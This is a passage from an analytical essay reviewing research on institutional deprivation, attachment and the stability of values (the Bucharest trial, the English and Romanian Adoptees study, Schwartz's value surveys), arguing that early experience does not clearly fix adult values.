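Foster care may have had a lasting effect when the age of placement did not because the two comparisons cover very different stretches of time. The earliest and latest foster placements were about two years apart, while many children in the usual-care group waited much longer for a family, and some never got one. A delay of several years may have lasting effects even if a delay of several months does not. The comparison within the foster group also included only about half as many children, which makes a small remaining effect of age easier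 to miss. And because every foster child had moved by 33 months, we can't infer from the fading of the age effect what happens to children who wait until they are five or ten.

The trial gives strong evidence that early family care helps, but much weaker evidence that the children's age was the reason. Humphreys and colleagues argue that the comparison between the two assigned groups itself demonstrates a timing effect, because a change of care before the age of three alters later development. But the foster group had family care sooner and spent less time in institutions, and the project's foster families may have offered better care than the families that other children joined later. The trial can't separate the effects of these differences.

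The findings on IQ show the same pattern. Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues (2007), in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children*, tracked the children to 54 months and found that those who had stayed in institutions scored markedly below those who had moved to foster care. Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, followed the groups to age 18 and found that the foster group's IQ was still nine points higher on average. The programme aimed to improve the relationship between child and caregiver, and the foster parents had received no training in raising IQ.

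Megan Hare of Tulane University and colleagues studied how well the participants managed everyday life at nearly 19, in a paper published in *Developmental Psychology*. A conference listing from the Society for Research in Child Development, *Effects of Early Adversity Last Into Young Adulthood*, indicates that the project used the Vineland scales, which cover communication, social skills and daily living. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the foster group functioned on average like typical people aged 15.2 and the usual-care group like typical people aged 12.5. Both groups were well behind participants who had never lived in an institution. These figures are less certain than the early ones because only 93 of the original 136 children took part.

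Hare and colleagues also had two staff members who knew each family rate the quality of care participants received at 12 and 16. Better care at those ages statistically accounted for at least part of the foster group's advantage. If this link is causal, some of the benefit in early adulthood came from the care the teenagers were getting, and early placement helped by leading to that care. A benefit can last sixteen years because its cause continues, even if the first years fixed nothing. However, the quality of care in adolescence was not randomised, and more capable teenagers may be easier to look after well.

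### The adoptees in Britain

The English and Romanian Adoptees study compared 165 children adopted from Romania with 52 children adopted within the UK who had not suffered deprivation, so adoption itself couldn't explain the differences between the groups. The Romanian children were between two weeks and 43 months old on arrival. Most had lived in institutions with too little food, very poor hygiene and hardly any personal attention, and most were far behind in their development.

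According to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, the children had entered the institutions very early in life, and almost none left before the government fell. So a child who left after two years had usually stayed that long because of when they were born, rather than because families had passed them over. This removes much of the worry that adoptive parents took the healthiest babies first.

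Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, checked whether the 67 children who had spent less than six months in an institution differed in other ways from the 98 who had spent longer. The groups didn't differ significantly in birth weight or in a small set of genes associated with developmental problems. Deaths in the institutions may even have made the long-stay group hardier, since by some estimates infections killed 40% of the children each winter. In that case, the study would understate the effect of long deprivation on a typical child.

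Six months was the dividing line because earlier work on the same children had found a jump in risk among those deprived for six to twelve months. Adoptees with less than six months of deprivation had about as few problems as the UK group. That short-stay group is a little misleading, though, because 21 of its 67 children had come straight from their homes and had never lived in an institution. When the children were six, the researchers had also described overfriendliness as rising steadily with the length of deprivation. A jump at six months could reflect either the children's age when the deprivation ended or the amount of deprivation they had experienced.

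The results in young adulthood are ambiguous in the same way. Only the long-stay group had clearly higher rates of symptoms, but in two of the three rows below, its members' circumstances look more like the end of a gradual trend across the groups.

| At ages 22 to 25, unless stated | UK adoptees | Under six months | Over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| No qualifications above GCSE, the exams taken at 16 | 19% | 33% | 40% |
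| Used mental health services between 15 and 23 | 10% | 23% | 43% |

The differences between the short-stay group and the UK group in qualifications and service use are not statistically significant, and with so few people they could be due to chance. They are still a reason not to assume that six months in an institution is safe.

Disinhibited social engagement, inattention and overactivity, and symptoms resembling autism were more common among the long-deprived adoptees at six and remained so at 22 to 25. Their symptoms of disinhibited social engagement declined between the ages of six and fifteen and then levelled off, but the other groups had few such symptoms at any age, so a gap persisted. In their twenties, the long-deprived adoptees' odds of a worse rating for these symptoms were still about twelve times those of the UK group, with a wide margin of error.

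Low IQ, by contrast, largely disappeared. At six and eleven, the long-stay group was far more likely than the UK group to have an IQ below 80, but by adulthood the difference had gone. Most of the improvement came after the age of 15, much later than would be expected if intelligence had an early critical period. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues call this "compelling evidence for long-term neuroplasticity in human beings". However, a change of test could have contributed to the sudden improvement, because the adult assessment used only two parts of an IQ test where the earlier one had used four. The group's average IQ had also recovered only partially, reaching the normal range but remaining somewhat below that of the less deprived adoptees.

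Emotional problems such as low mood and worry followed the opposite pattern. They were no more common in the long-stay group at six, and only slightly more common at eleven and fifteen, but by the early twenties they were three to four times as common as in the other groups. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues suggest two explanations. Years of difficulty with attention and social life may have worn people down, or early deprivation may have made their stress systems more sensitive in a way that became apparent only in adulthood. In the first explanation, deprivation acted indirectly, through the difficulties that followed it. The second is closer to the idea of a sensitive period, because the harm would have been present but hidden from the start. The study can't show which is right, but in either case a researcher who had stopped at age six would have concluded that deprivation had not affected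 emotional health.

Individuals also differed in ways the averages don't show. Of the 72 adoptees who had experienced more than six months of extreme deprivation and took part as adults, 15, about a fifth, had stayed below the threshold for every problem the study was designed to detect at every assessment, while 18 had been above the threshold for at least one problem every time. The thresholds were partly arbitrary, and people below them could still have had difficulties. But any account on which early deprivation fixes later social behaviour has to explain those 15, and the researchers' first suggestion is genetic differences between the children.

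### Professional help and later improvement

Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues found in 2026 that the link between professional help and later improvement varied with the kind of help and the kind of problem. By age 11, 27% of the Romanian adoptees had received psychological therapy and 45% had received special support at school. The researchers estimated how each person's symptoms changed between 11 and the early twenties, and compared those changes with the help the person had received.

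The link was modest but held for autism symptoms, attention problems, disinhibited social engagement (overfriendliness) and IQ, even after the researchers allowed for the length of deprivation and for problems such as bullying. Therapy was more closely associated with improvement in attention and overfriendliness, and school support with improvement in autism symptoms and IQ. Neither predicted better mental health in adulthood. The researchers think this may be because the help was aimed at developmental difficulties and did little about friendships or bullying.

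The severity of the children's symptoms at the start could explain part of the pattern. Children with severe symptoms were more likely to receive help and had more room to improve. Unusually bad scores also tend to be followed by less extreme ones, even without help. Two other results in the paper suggest that something like this was happening. Longer deprivation went with greater improvement in overfriendliness and IQ, and in the simplest analysis, a harder childhood, with more bullying and family trouble, went with greater improvement in autism and attention symptoms. This is probably because the children who had been through the most started with more severe problems, and so had more room to improve.

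Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues partly addressed this by dividing the adoptees into those with more and fewer autism symptoms at 11. For most outcomes, the association between help and improvement was similar in size in both halves, though generally statistically significant only in the half with more symptoms. That makes it less likely that different starting points fully explain the association. A trial would settle the matter, but the researchers consider it unethical to withhold help from such children for comparison.

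### Why overfriendliness outlasts withdrawal

A withdrawn child in an institution has no one to become attached to, and a family provides someone. The signs of the disorder are mostly missing attachment behaviours. The child has no preferred adult, does not seek comfort and does not respond to it. These signs largely disappear, almost by definition, once the child has formed a bond. The foster children recovered within months, whether they moved before or after their second birthday, which suggests that their capacity to form a bond was intact and they had only lacked someone to bond with.

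Overfriendliness seems to be a different problem from a lack of attachment, because it often persists after a child becomes attached. In the British study, 53% of the indiscriminately friendly six-year-olds were securely attached to their adoptive parents, compared with 79% of the other children, so the two were somewhat related at that age. When the adoptees were adults, the researchers found no association between overfriendliness and how secure they felt with their parents. Fox and colleagues likewise found that, in the Bucharest institutions, a child's overfriendliness was unrelated to how far the child had formed an attachment or to the quality of care at that time.

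One possible explanation is that the behaviour is useful in an institution. Where staff come and go and each looks after many children, a child who approaches every adult gets more attention than one who waits for a particular person. A family removes the need for the habit but doesn't necessarily teach the child to be wary. Parents may correct a child who climbs onto a stranger's lap, but many strangers smile at a friendly four-year-old, and some adults with this history have found their openness helps in sales jobs. The habit may last partly because people keep rewarding it.

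This matters for premise 3, the claim about resistance to later reinforcement. Loving parents give a withdrawn child constant practice in what the child can't yet do. An overfriendly child gets affection from them too, but never found affection difficult. So the fact that overfriendliness persists in good families doesn't show that it would resist a treatment that directly taught a child to read social cues and keep a distance from strangers. The Bucharest researchers have proposed such training.

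It remains possible that early deprivation alters the development of brain systems that distinguish familiar people from strangers, and that a later family can't undo the change. Neither study tested this directly. In Bucharest, the number of times a child had changed home predicted withdrawn behaviour at 12 but not disinhibited behaviour. This would fit a biological explanation, since it could mean that later events had less influence on disinhibited behaviour. But the share of life spent in institutions, including the later years, predicted both. Disinhibited behaviour also doesn't always persist. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* cites a more recent study in which both kinds of symptoms tended to decrease after children joined families.

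### Bowlby's age limit

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, stated the best-known version of the idea of an early window. In a 1951 report for the World Health Organization, he made what amounts to a strict critical-period claim, writing that even good mothering is almost useless if it comes after the age of about two and a half.

The Bucharest trial supports Bowlby's general view that infants need a committed caregiver and that institutions fail to provide one. It hardly tests his age limit of two and a half, because nearly all the foster children were placed before that age and the oldest was only three months past it. If attachment had become almost impossible by then, the children placed after 24 months might be expected to have done very badly. They were less often securely attached at 42 months than the children placed earlier, but their withdrawn behaviour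 receded as fully.

Adoption studies include older children, and their results are harder to reconcile with the limit. Barbara Tizard and colleagues followed children who had entered institutions mostly at birth and stayed until they were at least two. Some then joined families between the ages of two and four. At four, none of the children living with families showed the withdrawn form of attachment disorder, although a minority were still overfriendly. The same pattern appeared in the British study of Romanian adoptees, whose oldest children arrived at 43 months. As young adults, 68% of its long-deprived group described a good relationship with their adoptive parents, compared with 50% of the UK adoptees. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the long-deprived group could not benefit from good parents. The study did not report this figure separately for those who arrived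 after two and a half, and no one has yet randomly assigned children of four or five to families, so it is still uncertain how much a first family can help at that age.

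## Whether the deprivation studies measured values

The Romanian studies bear directly on premise 2, the step from traits to values, only if the researchers measured values. Measuring values would have meant finding out what someone chooses, or thinks right, when two things they care about conflict, such as telling the truth and sparing a friend's feelings. The researchers in Bucharest and Britain mostly wanted to know which children were developing badly, and chose their tests to find that out.

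### What each instrument measures

In the table, a capacity is something a person is able to do.

| Instrument | What researchers record | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| IQ tests | Reasoning, vocabulary and similar skills | Capacity |
| Strange Situation | Whether a young child uses a caregiver as a source of safety | Attachment |
| Caregiver interviews about attachment disorders | Whether the child seeks comfort, and how the child treats strangers | Attachment and social disposition |
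| Observed behaviour with strangers | Going off with a stranger, intrusive remarks or touching | Social disposition |
| Symptom questionnaires | Worry, inattention, aggression, rule-breaking | Mostly emotional and behavioural dispositions |
| Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits | Guilt, concern for others, effort, display of feeling | Disposition, with some items close to values |

These measures don't move together, so a result on one doesn't establish a result on another. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* describes studies by Hodges and Tizard in which most children from institutions still had seriously disturbed attachments even though their IQ scores may have returned to normal. The current American diagnostic manual also separates attachment from overfriendliness. It no longer counts the lack of a preferred caregiver as a symptom of the disinhibited disorder, as Lehmann,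 Monette and colleagues (2018) explain in *Development and Examination of the Reactive Attachment Disorder*.

Overfriendliness may be partly due to poor inhibitory control (the ability to hold back an impulse). Gorter, Helder and colleagues followed internationally adopted children through four rounds of testing to see whether this or the children's attachment environment better explained why the behaviour persists. If inhibitory control is the better explanation, a child who walks off with a stranger may simply have failed to stop, so the behaviour doesn't show what the child cares about.

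Direct observation doesn't remove this ambiguity. A child in Bucharest who followed the stranger at the door could have been curious, obedient or eager for company. In the British study, interviewers who had never met the adoptees visited them as adults and recorded any intrusive remarks or unwanted touching. They saw some such behaviour in 41% of the long-deprived adults whom parents had described as overfriendly, and in about 1% of adults with little or no deprivation. The behaviour is therefore real, but it shows only how these adults treat people they have just met.

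Symptom questionnaires come closer to measuring morals, because parents and teachers report fighting and rule-breaking, but they report how often a child does these things and rarely why. A boy who lashes out in a temper and is ashamed afterwards can get the same score as one who hits smaller children for their money, although only the second clearly cares more about his own gain than about hurting others.

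### Callous-unemotional traits

In both studies, the measure closest to values was the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, a questionnaire on which a parent or the young person rates 24 statements from 0 to 3. Callous-unemotional traits are low empathy, little guilt and shallow emotion. Someone who feels no guilt about hurting people probably gives their pain little weight when deciding what to do. But only some of the statements are about guilt and other people's feelings. Others are about effort at school or work and whether the person shows emotion. A kind teenager who is lazy and reserved would therefore score higher than an equally kind one who is diligent and open.

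Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, assessed 95 children from the randomised trial and 50 who had never lived in an institution, at an average age of almost 13. The children who had lived in institutions scored higher for callous-unemotional traits. Whether foster care helped depends on how the scores are treated. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023) report in their review, *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, that the foster and usual-care groups did not differ significantly on the continuous scale, but that children in usual care were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off set two standard deviations above the sample mean. The effect was stronger in boys, and among boys foster care did lower the scores.

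The ratio of 7.2 is weaker evidence than it looks because it must depend on a handful of children. If scores followed a bell curve, only about two children in a hundred would pass such a cut-off, though questionnaire scores are often more lopsided. The same cut-off also did not distinguish children who had ever lived in an institution from those who had not, although including the foster children, whom the trial had helped, would have diluted that comparison. Foster care may well have prevented a few severe cases, but the trial gives much weaker grounds for thinking that foster care changed how much the typical child cared about others.

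The finding about caregivers is more interesting for premise 2. The researchers had rated the caregivers when the children were 42 months old. In boys, the caregivers' responsiveness to distress, but not their warmth, statistically accounted for the effect of foster care on callous-unemotional traits nine years later. A boy whose own crying brings help may learn to respond when someone else cries. However, the draw assigned children to placements, not responsiveness to caregivers. Caregivers may respond more readily to a boy who shows his distress clearly, and such a boy might have become less callous in any case. The explanation also leaves open why girls showed no such effect.

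In the British results, the questionnaire was only loosely tied to conduct. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, counted the highest-scoring fifth of the adoptees as high in these traits at about 15. Of the 22 teenagers whose parents rated them high, 19 did not have conduct disorder, a persistent pattern of serious aggression, theft, deceit or rule-breaking. Of the 25 who rated themselves high, 24 did not have it. Good adoptive homes may have kept callousness from turning into harmful acts, or the questionnaire may have measured something different in these children than it does in young offenders. But only seven of the 120 teenagers rated by their parents had conduct disorder, and three of those seven had high scores, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

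The scores also depend on who fills in the form. Parents and teenagers agreed only moderately (a correlation of .57). Pasalich and colleagues note that the parents' average was above a published threshold for raised scores in the community, while the teenagers' average was below the corresponding threshold for self-reports. Teenagers may rate themselves too favourably, but parents see behaviour and have to guess at what lies behind it. Some children learn to switch off their feelings after severe trauma, and Pasalich and colleagues suggest that these children may "display a mask of callousness". A numb teenager would look cold to a parent but might still consider cruelty wrong.

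High and low scorers in Britain did not differ significantly in how long they had spent in an institution, but the p-value of .08 was close enough to the usual .05 threshold that time may still have had an effect. High scorers also had IQs about nine points lower and more diagnoses of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Attention problems could raise a score for lack of effort without making anyone less kind.

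### Trust and sharing

One advantage of economic games over questionnaires is that participants have to choose. *To trust or not to trust* (Pitula et al., 2017) compared 53 young people adopted from institutions abroad, at about age one on average, with 33 who had never been institutionalised or adopted. The participants' average age was 12.9. In each round, they decided whether to share coins with a new anonymous peer, who might return a larger number or keep everything. The researchers varied how trustworthy the peers were from one block of rounds to the next. They also ran a computerised lottery with the same choices and odds to distinguish wariness of people from wariness of risk.

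The comparison group tended to share more with peers than they put into the lottery, and kept sharing even after some peers had failed to reciprocate. The adopted group shared less with peers than they put into the lottery, especially if they were over a year old when adopted, and they adjusted quickly to how peers behaved. Pitula and colleagues interpret this as support for a sensitive period for trust. But age and length of deprivation overlap here too. Since none of the comparison group was adopted, adoption itself or conditions before birth could account for part of the difference.

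Even if the interpretation is right, trust in this game is largely an expectation about what other people will do. Two players could value fairness equally and share different amounts because only one expects to be cheated. The researchers acknowledge that the adopted players' quick adjustments may even have made their trust more accurate. The result is also in tension with the overfriendliness that institutions produce. Young people with this kind of history may approach strangers more freely than others and yet trust them less with coins, so friendliness is a poor guide even to another social disposition.

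A public goods game comes closer to measuring a value. Each player decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone, and a selfish player can take a share without contributing. *Getting less than their fair share* (Keil, Perren, Schlesier-Michel et al., 2018) used such a game with children aged 9 to 16 and found that maltreated players were "hyper-cooperative yet vulnerable to exploitation". Their contributions could come from a strong sense of fairness, or from fear of what other children do to those who hold back. Maltreatment is different from growing up in an institution, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that early adversity produces selfishness.

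Trust also keeps changing long after infancy. *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust* followed 570 people aged 14 to 25 for about a year and a half. Each played ten rounds as an investor who received 20 coins and decided how many to give to a partner, which was actually a computer program. Trust rose from adolescence into young adulthood, but less in people who reported family adversity. The researchers' best explanation for the general rise was that people became less averse to social risk with age, which again concerns expectations and willingness to take social risks more than standards. *Trust in adolescence*, a review, adds that more trusting players had better relationships with peers three years later, particularly if their families had treated them badly.

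### How stable attachment is in ordinary families

Early experience could still fix values indirectly if values grow out of the early bond and that bond stays much the same for life. But in ordinary families, the security of the bond is only moderately stable even in early childhood. *Early childhood attachment stability and change*, a meta-analysis that pooled studies using methods based on the Strange Situation, found a correlation of .28 between security at one stage and at a later one, from infancy to the start of school. The earlier result therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in the later one. The true figure may be lower, because there were signs that journals had favoured significant results.

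Another meta-analysis covered 127 papers and more than 21,000 attachments from infancy to early adulthood, and found an average correlation of .39. Stability was higher over gaps of less than two years than over gaps of more than five, and was not significant over gaps longer than 15 years. It was also lower in families at risk than in ordinary middle-class families.

Psychologists disagree about what remains of the early bond after such changes. Fraley (2002), in *Attachment Stability From Infancy to Adulthood*, contrasts two views. On the prototype view, a child keeps a representation of the first relationships, and it influences later ones throughout life. On the revisionist view, new experience overwrites that representation, and its influence eventually disappears.

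The two views predict different changes in the correlation between earlier and later security as the gap between measurements grows. Suppose that the correlation from one year to the next is .8. If each year's security depends only on the previous year's and on new experience, the correlation is .8 to the tenth power, or about .11, over ten years and about .01 over twenty. With a lasting prototype, the correlation falls at first but then levels off above zero, at .3 for example. Only studies that measure security many years apart can distinguish the two views.

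Fraley's own meta-analysis found moderate stability over the first 19 years of life, which favoured the prototype view. Two other studies also favoured it. *Stability of Attachment Style in Adolescence*, by Jones, Fraley and colleagues, followed 176 teenagers for five years from about the age of 14, and *An empirical test of prototype and revisionist models of attachment stability* followed 157 children for six years from about 11. But a stable core in a 14-year-old need not date from infancy. It could have formed at nine, or reflect temperament, or persist because the teenager still lives with the same parents. The larger meta-analysis found no significant stability beyond 15 years, which fits the revisionist view better, although a faint trace would be easy to miss.

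Changes in a child's circumstances seem to matter too. In the twenty-year follow-up *Attachment security in infancy and early adulthood*, 8 of the 18 people (44%) whose mothers had reported serious negative events, such as life-threatening illness or abuse, changed attachment category, compared with 7 of the other 32 (22%). The researchers call the difference significant, but an ordinary two-sided test on these counts gives a p-value of about .09, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

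In the newest study, *A Prospective Longitudinal Study*, Dugan, Kunkel and colleagues (2025) followed 705 people in the United States from infancy to an average age of 28.6. As adults, the participants reported how much they worried about rejection and avoided closeness, both in general and with particular people. The early quality of the relationship with the mother typically accounted for about 3% of the variation in these answers. Childhood friendships accounted for 10 to 11% of the variation in avoidance towards adult friends and romantic partners. Dugan and colleagues call early experience with caregivers foundational, but write that people's models of relationships "are not set in stone". Their figures are consistent with early experience having a weak lasting influence and with these models changing a great deal later.

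They also cite earlier findings that an adult's security in one close relationship correlates at only about .20 with security in another. For example, a woman may count on her mother but expect her husband to leave. A value, by definition, applies across situations, but adult attachment apparently carries over only weakly from one relationship to another.

If infancy accounts for so little of later attachment, attachment seems unlikely to carry values unchanged from infancy into adulthood. But that conclusion is about differences between children who nearly all had someone to attach to, and it may not apply to a child who had nobody.

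### An overfriendly adult with ordinary morals

A woman of 24 who spent her first two years in a Romanian institution might tell a stranger on the bus about her debts, hug the plumber and invite home a man she met an hour ago. She could still hand back the extra change when a shop assistant miscounts, refuse to lie to get a day off work, and hate to see anyone humiliated. For the adult interviews, the British researchers added questions about excessive self-disclosure and wariness of strangers to their earlier ones about overfriendliness. None concerned honesty or kindness, so this woman would get the same score as someone equally forward who charms strangers in order to rob them.

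It is harder to say whether she is typical. The British researchers compared 21 long-deprived adults who were overfriendly with 51 who were not. Parents' ratings on the callous-unemotional questionnaire averaged 33 for the overfriendly group and 21 for the others, whose average was close to the 20 for adults with little or no deprivation. Overfriendliness and apparent callousness therefore tended to occur together in this sample, which is some evidence that manners and morals are not cleanly separate.

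Parents supplied both ratings, though, and a parent worn out by one kind of behaviour may judge the child's other behaviour harshly. When the adoptees were 15, those with overfriendliness or other problems specific to deprivation scored higher than the rest on forms their parents filled in, but not on forms they filled in themselves. The overfriendly adults also had far more symptoms of ADHD than the others. They reported somewhat more conduct problems, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a real one.

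Pasalich and colleagues describe a clinical sample that includes a few children like the woman on the bus. Of 20 children with attachment problems, 15 had both the withdrawn and the disinhibited disorder, and all 15 showed marked callous-unemotional traits. None of the five with only the disinhibited disorder did. Some of this contrast follows from the definitions, because the diagnosis of the withdrawn disorder includes showing little emotional response to other people. But the five children show that overfriendliness can occur without apparent callousness.

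### Whether caring about others needs an early bond

A defender of premise 2 can accept that nobody measured values and still argue that values develop from an early bond. A ten-year-old can learn what fairness means, but it will guide her choices only if other people matter to her, and perhaps they come to matter because she and someone else once mattered to each other. Bowlby suggested something similar in 1944 when he linked early separation and a lack of parental care to an "affectionless" character in young delinquents. In support, Pasalich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which insecure attachment was associated with more callous or psychopathic traits. The Bucharest finding about responsiveness to boys' distress is also consistent with this argument.

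This is the best case for premise 2, and it would explain why the ordinary range of upbringings matters so little. Nearly every child in an ordinary family has some bond from which caring can develop, and differences in the bond's quality might matter little beyond that. But this supports less than the premise claims, because a bond that makes caring possible doesn't determine whom a person will care about, or whether she will put loyalty before honesty when the two conflict. Early deprivation could therefore weaken a whole group of values in the children who suffer it, even if what everyone else values stays open to change for years.

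However, many children in foster or institutional care show normal empathy and helpfulness for their age, according to Pasalich and colleagues. And if a secure bond were a special source of concern for others, it should predict social and emotional outcomes better than it predicts academic skills. *The predictive validity of the strange situation procedure* (2025) analysed two long-running American studies and found that infant security was related to academic skills as strongly as to social and emotional outcomes in one, and more strongly in the other. Security in infancy may partly be a sign of a home that is good for children in general.

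To test the reply, researchers would have to measure the bond before they measure concern for others. Wright, Hill and colleagues (2018) did this in *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous‐unemotional traits*. They observed 272 mothers playing with their babies at 29 weeks, assessed attachment at 14 months, and had mothers rate their children's callous-unemotional traits three times between the ages of two and a half and five. The design can show whether early care affects these traits through attachment, but only in families where almost every child has a caregiver, and only for traits as mothers report them.

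A stronger test would follow children who formed their first bond at different ages and then lived in similarly good families. Years later, researchers would have them choose privately, in several settings, between their own gain and someone else's welfare, and check that they all understood the rules and expected the same behaviour from others. If the children who bonded late still gave other people's welfare less weight, that would support the reply. If they had caught up, a later bond would be enough, though an early one might still help.

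## When values form and how stable they become

Nobody has run a study that could show whether caring about others depends on an early bond, but researchers have directly surveyed the values of schoolchildren and of adults up to old age. If premise 2 is right and the first years of life set people's values, children should already differ in their priorities by the time they can answer a questionnaire, and those differences should largely persist into adulthood.

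### How researchers measure values

Most of this work uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges ten basic values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (care for everyone, and for nature). Neighbouring values tend to lead to the same choices, while opposite values tend to conflict, as when a woman who wants to run her own life has to disappoint a family that expects her to follow its customs. The ten values also form four broad groups, with openness to change opposite conservation, and self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

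In Schwartz's first questionnaire, people rate a list of values as guiding principles in their lives. In his later Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read descriptions of people, each a sentence or two long, and rate how much they resemble each person. One description, for example, is of someone who thinks it important to be rich. Some people rate everything as important, so researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating from his or her scores, which leaves an order of priorities. This is close to a value as defined here, a standard for ranking options, but it is based on what people report rather than on observed choices. A boy who has learned at school that kindness is the right answer may rate it highly and still refuse to share.

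In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave the portrait questionnaire to 382 pupils who were ten years old at the start. Younger children can use a picture version, in which they sort drawings of a character's activities by how important each would be to them. Primary school children can do this, and their answers fall into roughly the same circle as adults'. No comparable test exists for two-year-olds, so the value surveys begin years after the ages at which the Romanian children suffered deprivation. They can only show whether something that formed before school was still there later.

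### Two meanings of "stable"

Researchers call a value stable in two senses. Rank-order stability is how well people keep their position relative to one another over time, which researchers measure as the correlation between earlier and later scores. Stability of the average is how little the group's average score changes. Suppose four people rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 6 at age 15 and again at 25.

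| | At 15 | At 25, if everyone moves together | At 25, if the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Chloe | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Dev | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Correlation with scores at 15 | | 1 | 0 |

In the middle column, all four people have changed a great deal, but rank-order stability is perfect. A high correlation is therefore compatible with everyone having taken on new values, provided they all changed by the same amount. In the last column, the average hasn't moved, but a person's score at 15 doesn't predict their score at 25.

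Psychologists usually describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five. People's rank on these traits relative to others stays fairly stable. But Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants and found that the traits' average levels change over a lifetime about as much as self-esteem, income or life satisfaction do, and often more. A sample of 887 Americans had expected personality to change less than nearly all the other things the study compared.

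Surveys that question people only once can't show whether their values have changed. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* covers a study of 80,814 adults in which older people cared more about conservation and younger people cared more about openness and self-enhancement. The older people may have changed, or they may have held the same priorities since they were young, when society was more conservative.

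A third measure tracks whether each person's values stay in the same order of priority over time. Its results need careful interpretation because most people in a society rank similar values near the top, so even two strangers' orders resemble each other. Researchers therefore also calculate a "distinctive" version, which compares only how each person's order differs from the average.

### Stability at different ages

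Michele Vecchione and his colleagues followed pupils from age ten and found that self-enhancement and openness to change became more important on average over two years. In a later study, *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel (2026) followed teenagers from about 15 to 18. Rank-order stability ranged from .30 for wanting freedom of action to .56 for obeying rules. Each teenager's order of priorities at the start correlated .66 on average with their order at the end. The correlation was only .45 after removing the order common to the group, so much of the apparent stability came from priorities that most of the teenagers shared.

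The oldest group took part from age 20 to 28, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016). The rank-order stability of their values was .69 over the first half of the study and .77 over the second. Average scores also changed, so these people's values were still shifting, but their order relative to one another became more stable.

More researchers have tracked personality than values, and the personality studies cover the whole lifespan. In *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) collected 3,217 correlations from 152 studies and adjusted them to a common interval of 6.7 years. The last four rows of the table come from their paper.

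| Age | Measured | Interval | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18 | Values | 3 years | .30 to .56 |
| 20 to 24 | Values | 4 years | .69 |
| 24 to 28 | Values | 4 years | .77 |
| Childhood | Personality | 6.7 years | .31 |
| College years | Personality | 6.7 years | .54 |
| 30 | Personality | 6.7 years | .64 |
| 50 to 70 | Personality | 6.7 years | about .74 |

The intervals differ, and correlations fall as intervals lengthen. If we assume that they fall at a steady rate, the personality figures for the college years and for age 30 become about .69 and .77 over four years, the same as the figures for values in the twenties. The assumption is crude, but *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, which measured both in the same American adults, similarly found that their values were nearly as stable as their personality traits over three years.

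The jump in stability between the teenagers and the twenty-year-olds is probably smaller than it looks. The study of teenagers split Schwartz's ten values into narrower ones, which usually leaves fewer questions for each and so more random error. Random error lowers a correlation even if nobody has changed. If each measurement has a reliability of .7, two measurements of a perfectly stable value will correlate at about .7. Younger respondents may also read the questions less carefully. Still, measurement error would have to be very large to turn a stability of .77 into .30.

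The pattern after 30 is less clear. Roberts and DelVecchio found that stability kept rising into the fifties. Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 with studies published since 2005, and in *Personality stability and change* they found that stability rose through early life but hardly increased after 25. Researchers also disagree about whether it falls in old age. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) traces this disagreement partly to choices of method. For values, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 for three years and found high stability throughout. The exception was women's conservation values, whose stability peaked at 50 and then declined.

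A person's position on a value at 15 only weakly predicts their position even at 18, while their position in their late twenties is a good predictor for the next few years. These figures suggest that if values settle at a particular time, it is between the middle teens and about 30 rather than in infancy.

High stability over a few years also allows for a great deal of change over a lifetime. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) compared the personalities of 1,795 Americans in high school and fifty years later. The average rank-order stability was .23, or .31 after correcting for measurement error. That is low, but higher than it should be if people simply drifted from wherever they last were, as on the revisionist view of attachment. With that kind of drift, even Roberts and DelVecchio's highest figure, .74, would shrink to about .11 over fifty years. Measurement error explains part of the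 difference, because it lowers each correlation but doesn't build up over time. The rest suggests that some influence on personality lasts for fifty years, though it need not be learned.

### Three accounts of attitude change

The debate over when people change is older among researchers who study social and political attitudes than among those who study values. Attitudes are narrower than values because they concern a particular thing, such as abortion or working mothers. But people often justify their attitudes by their values, and many more surveys have asked repeatedly about attitudes than about values.

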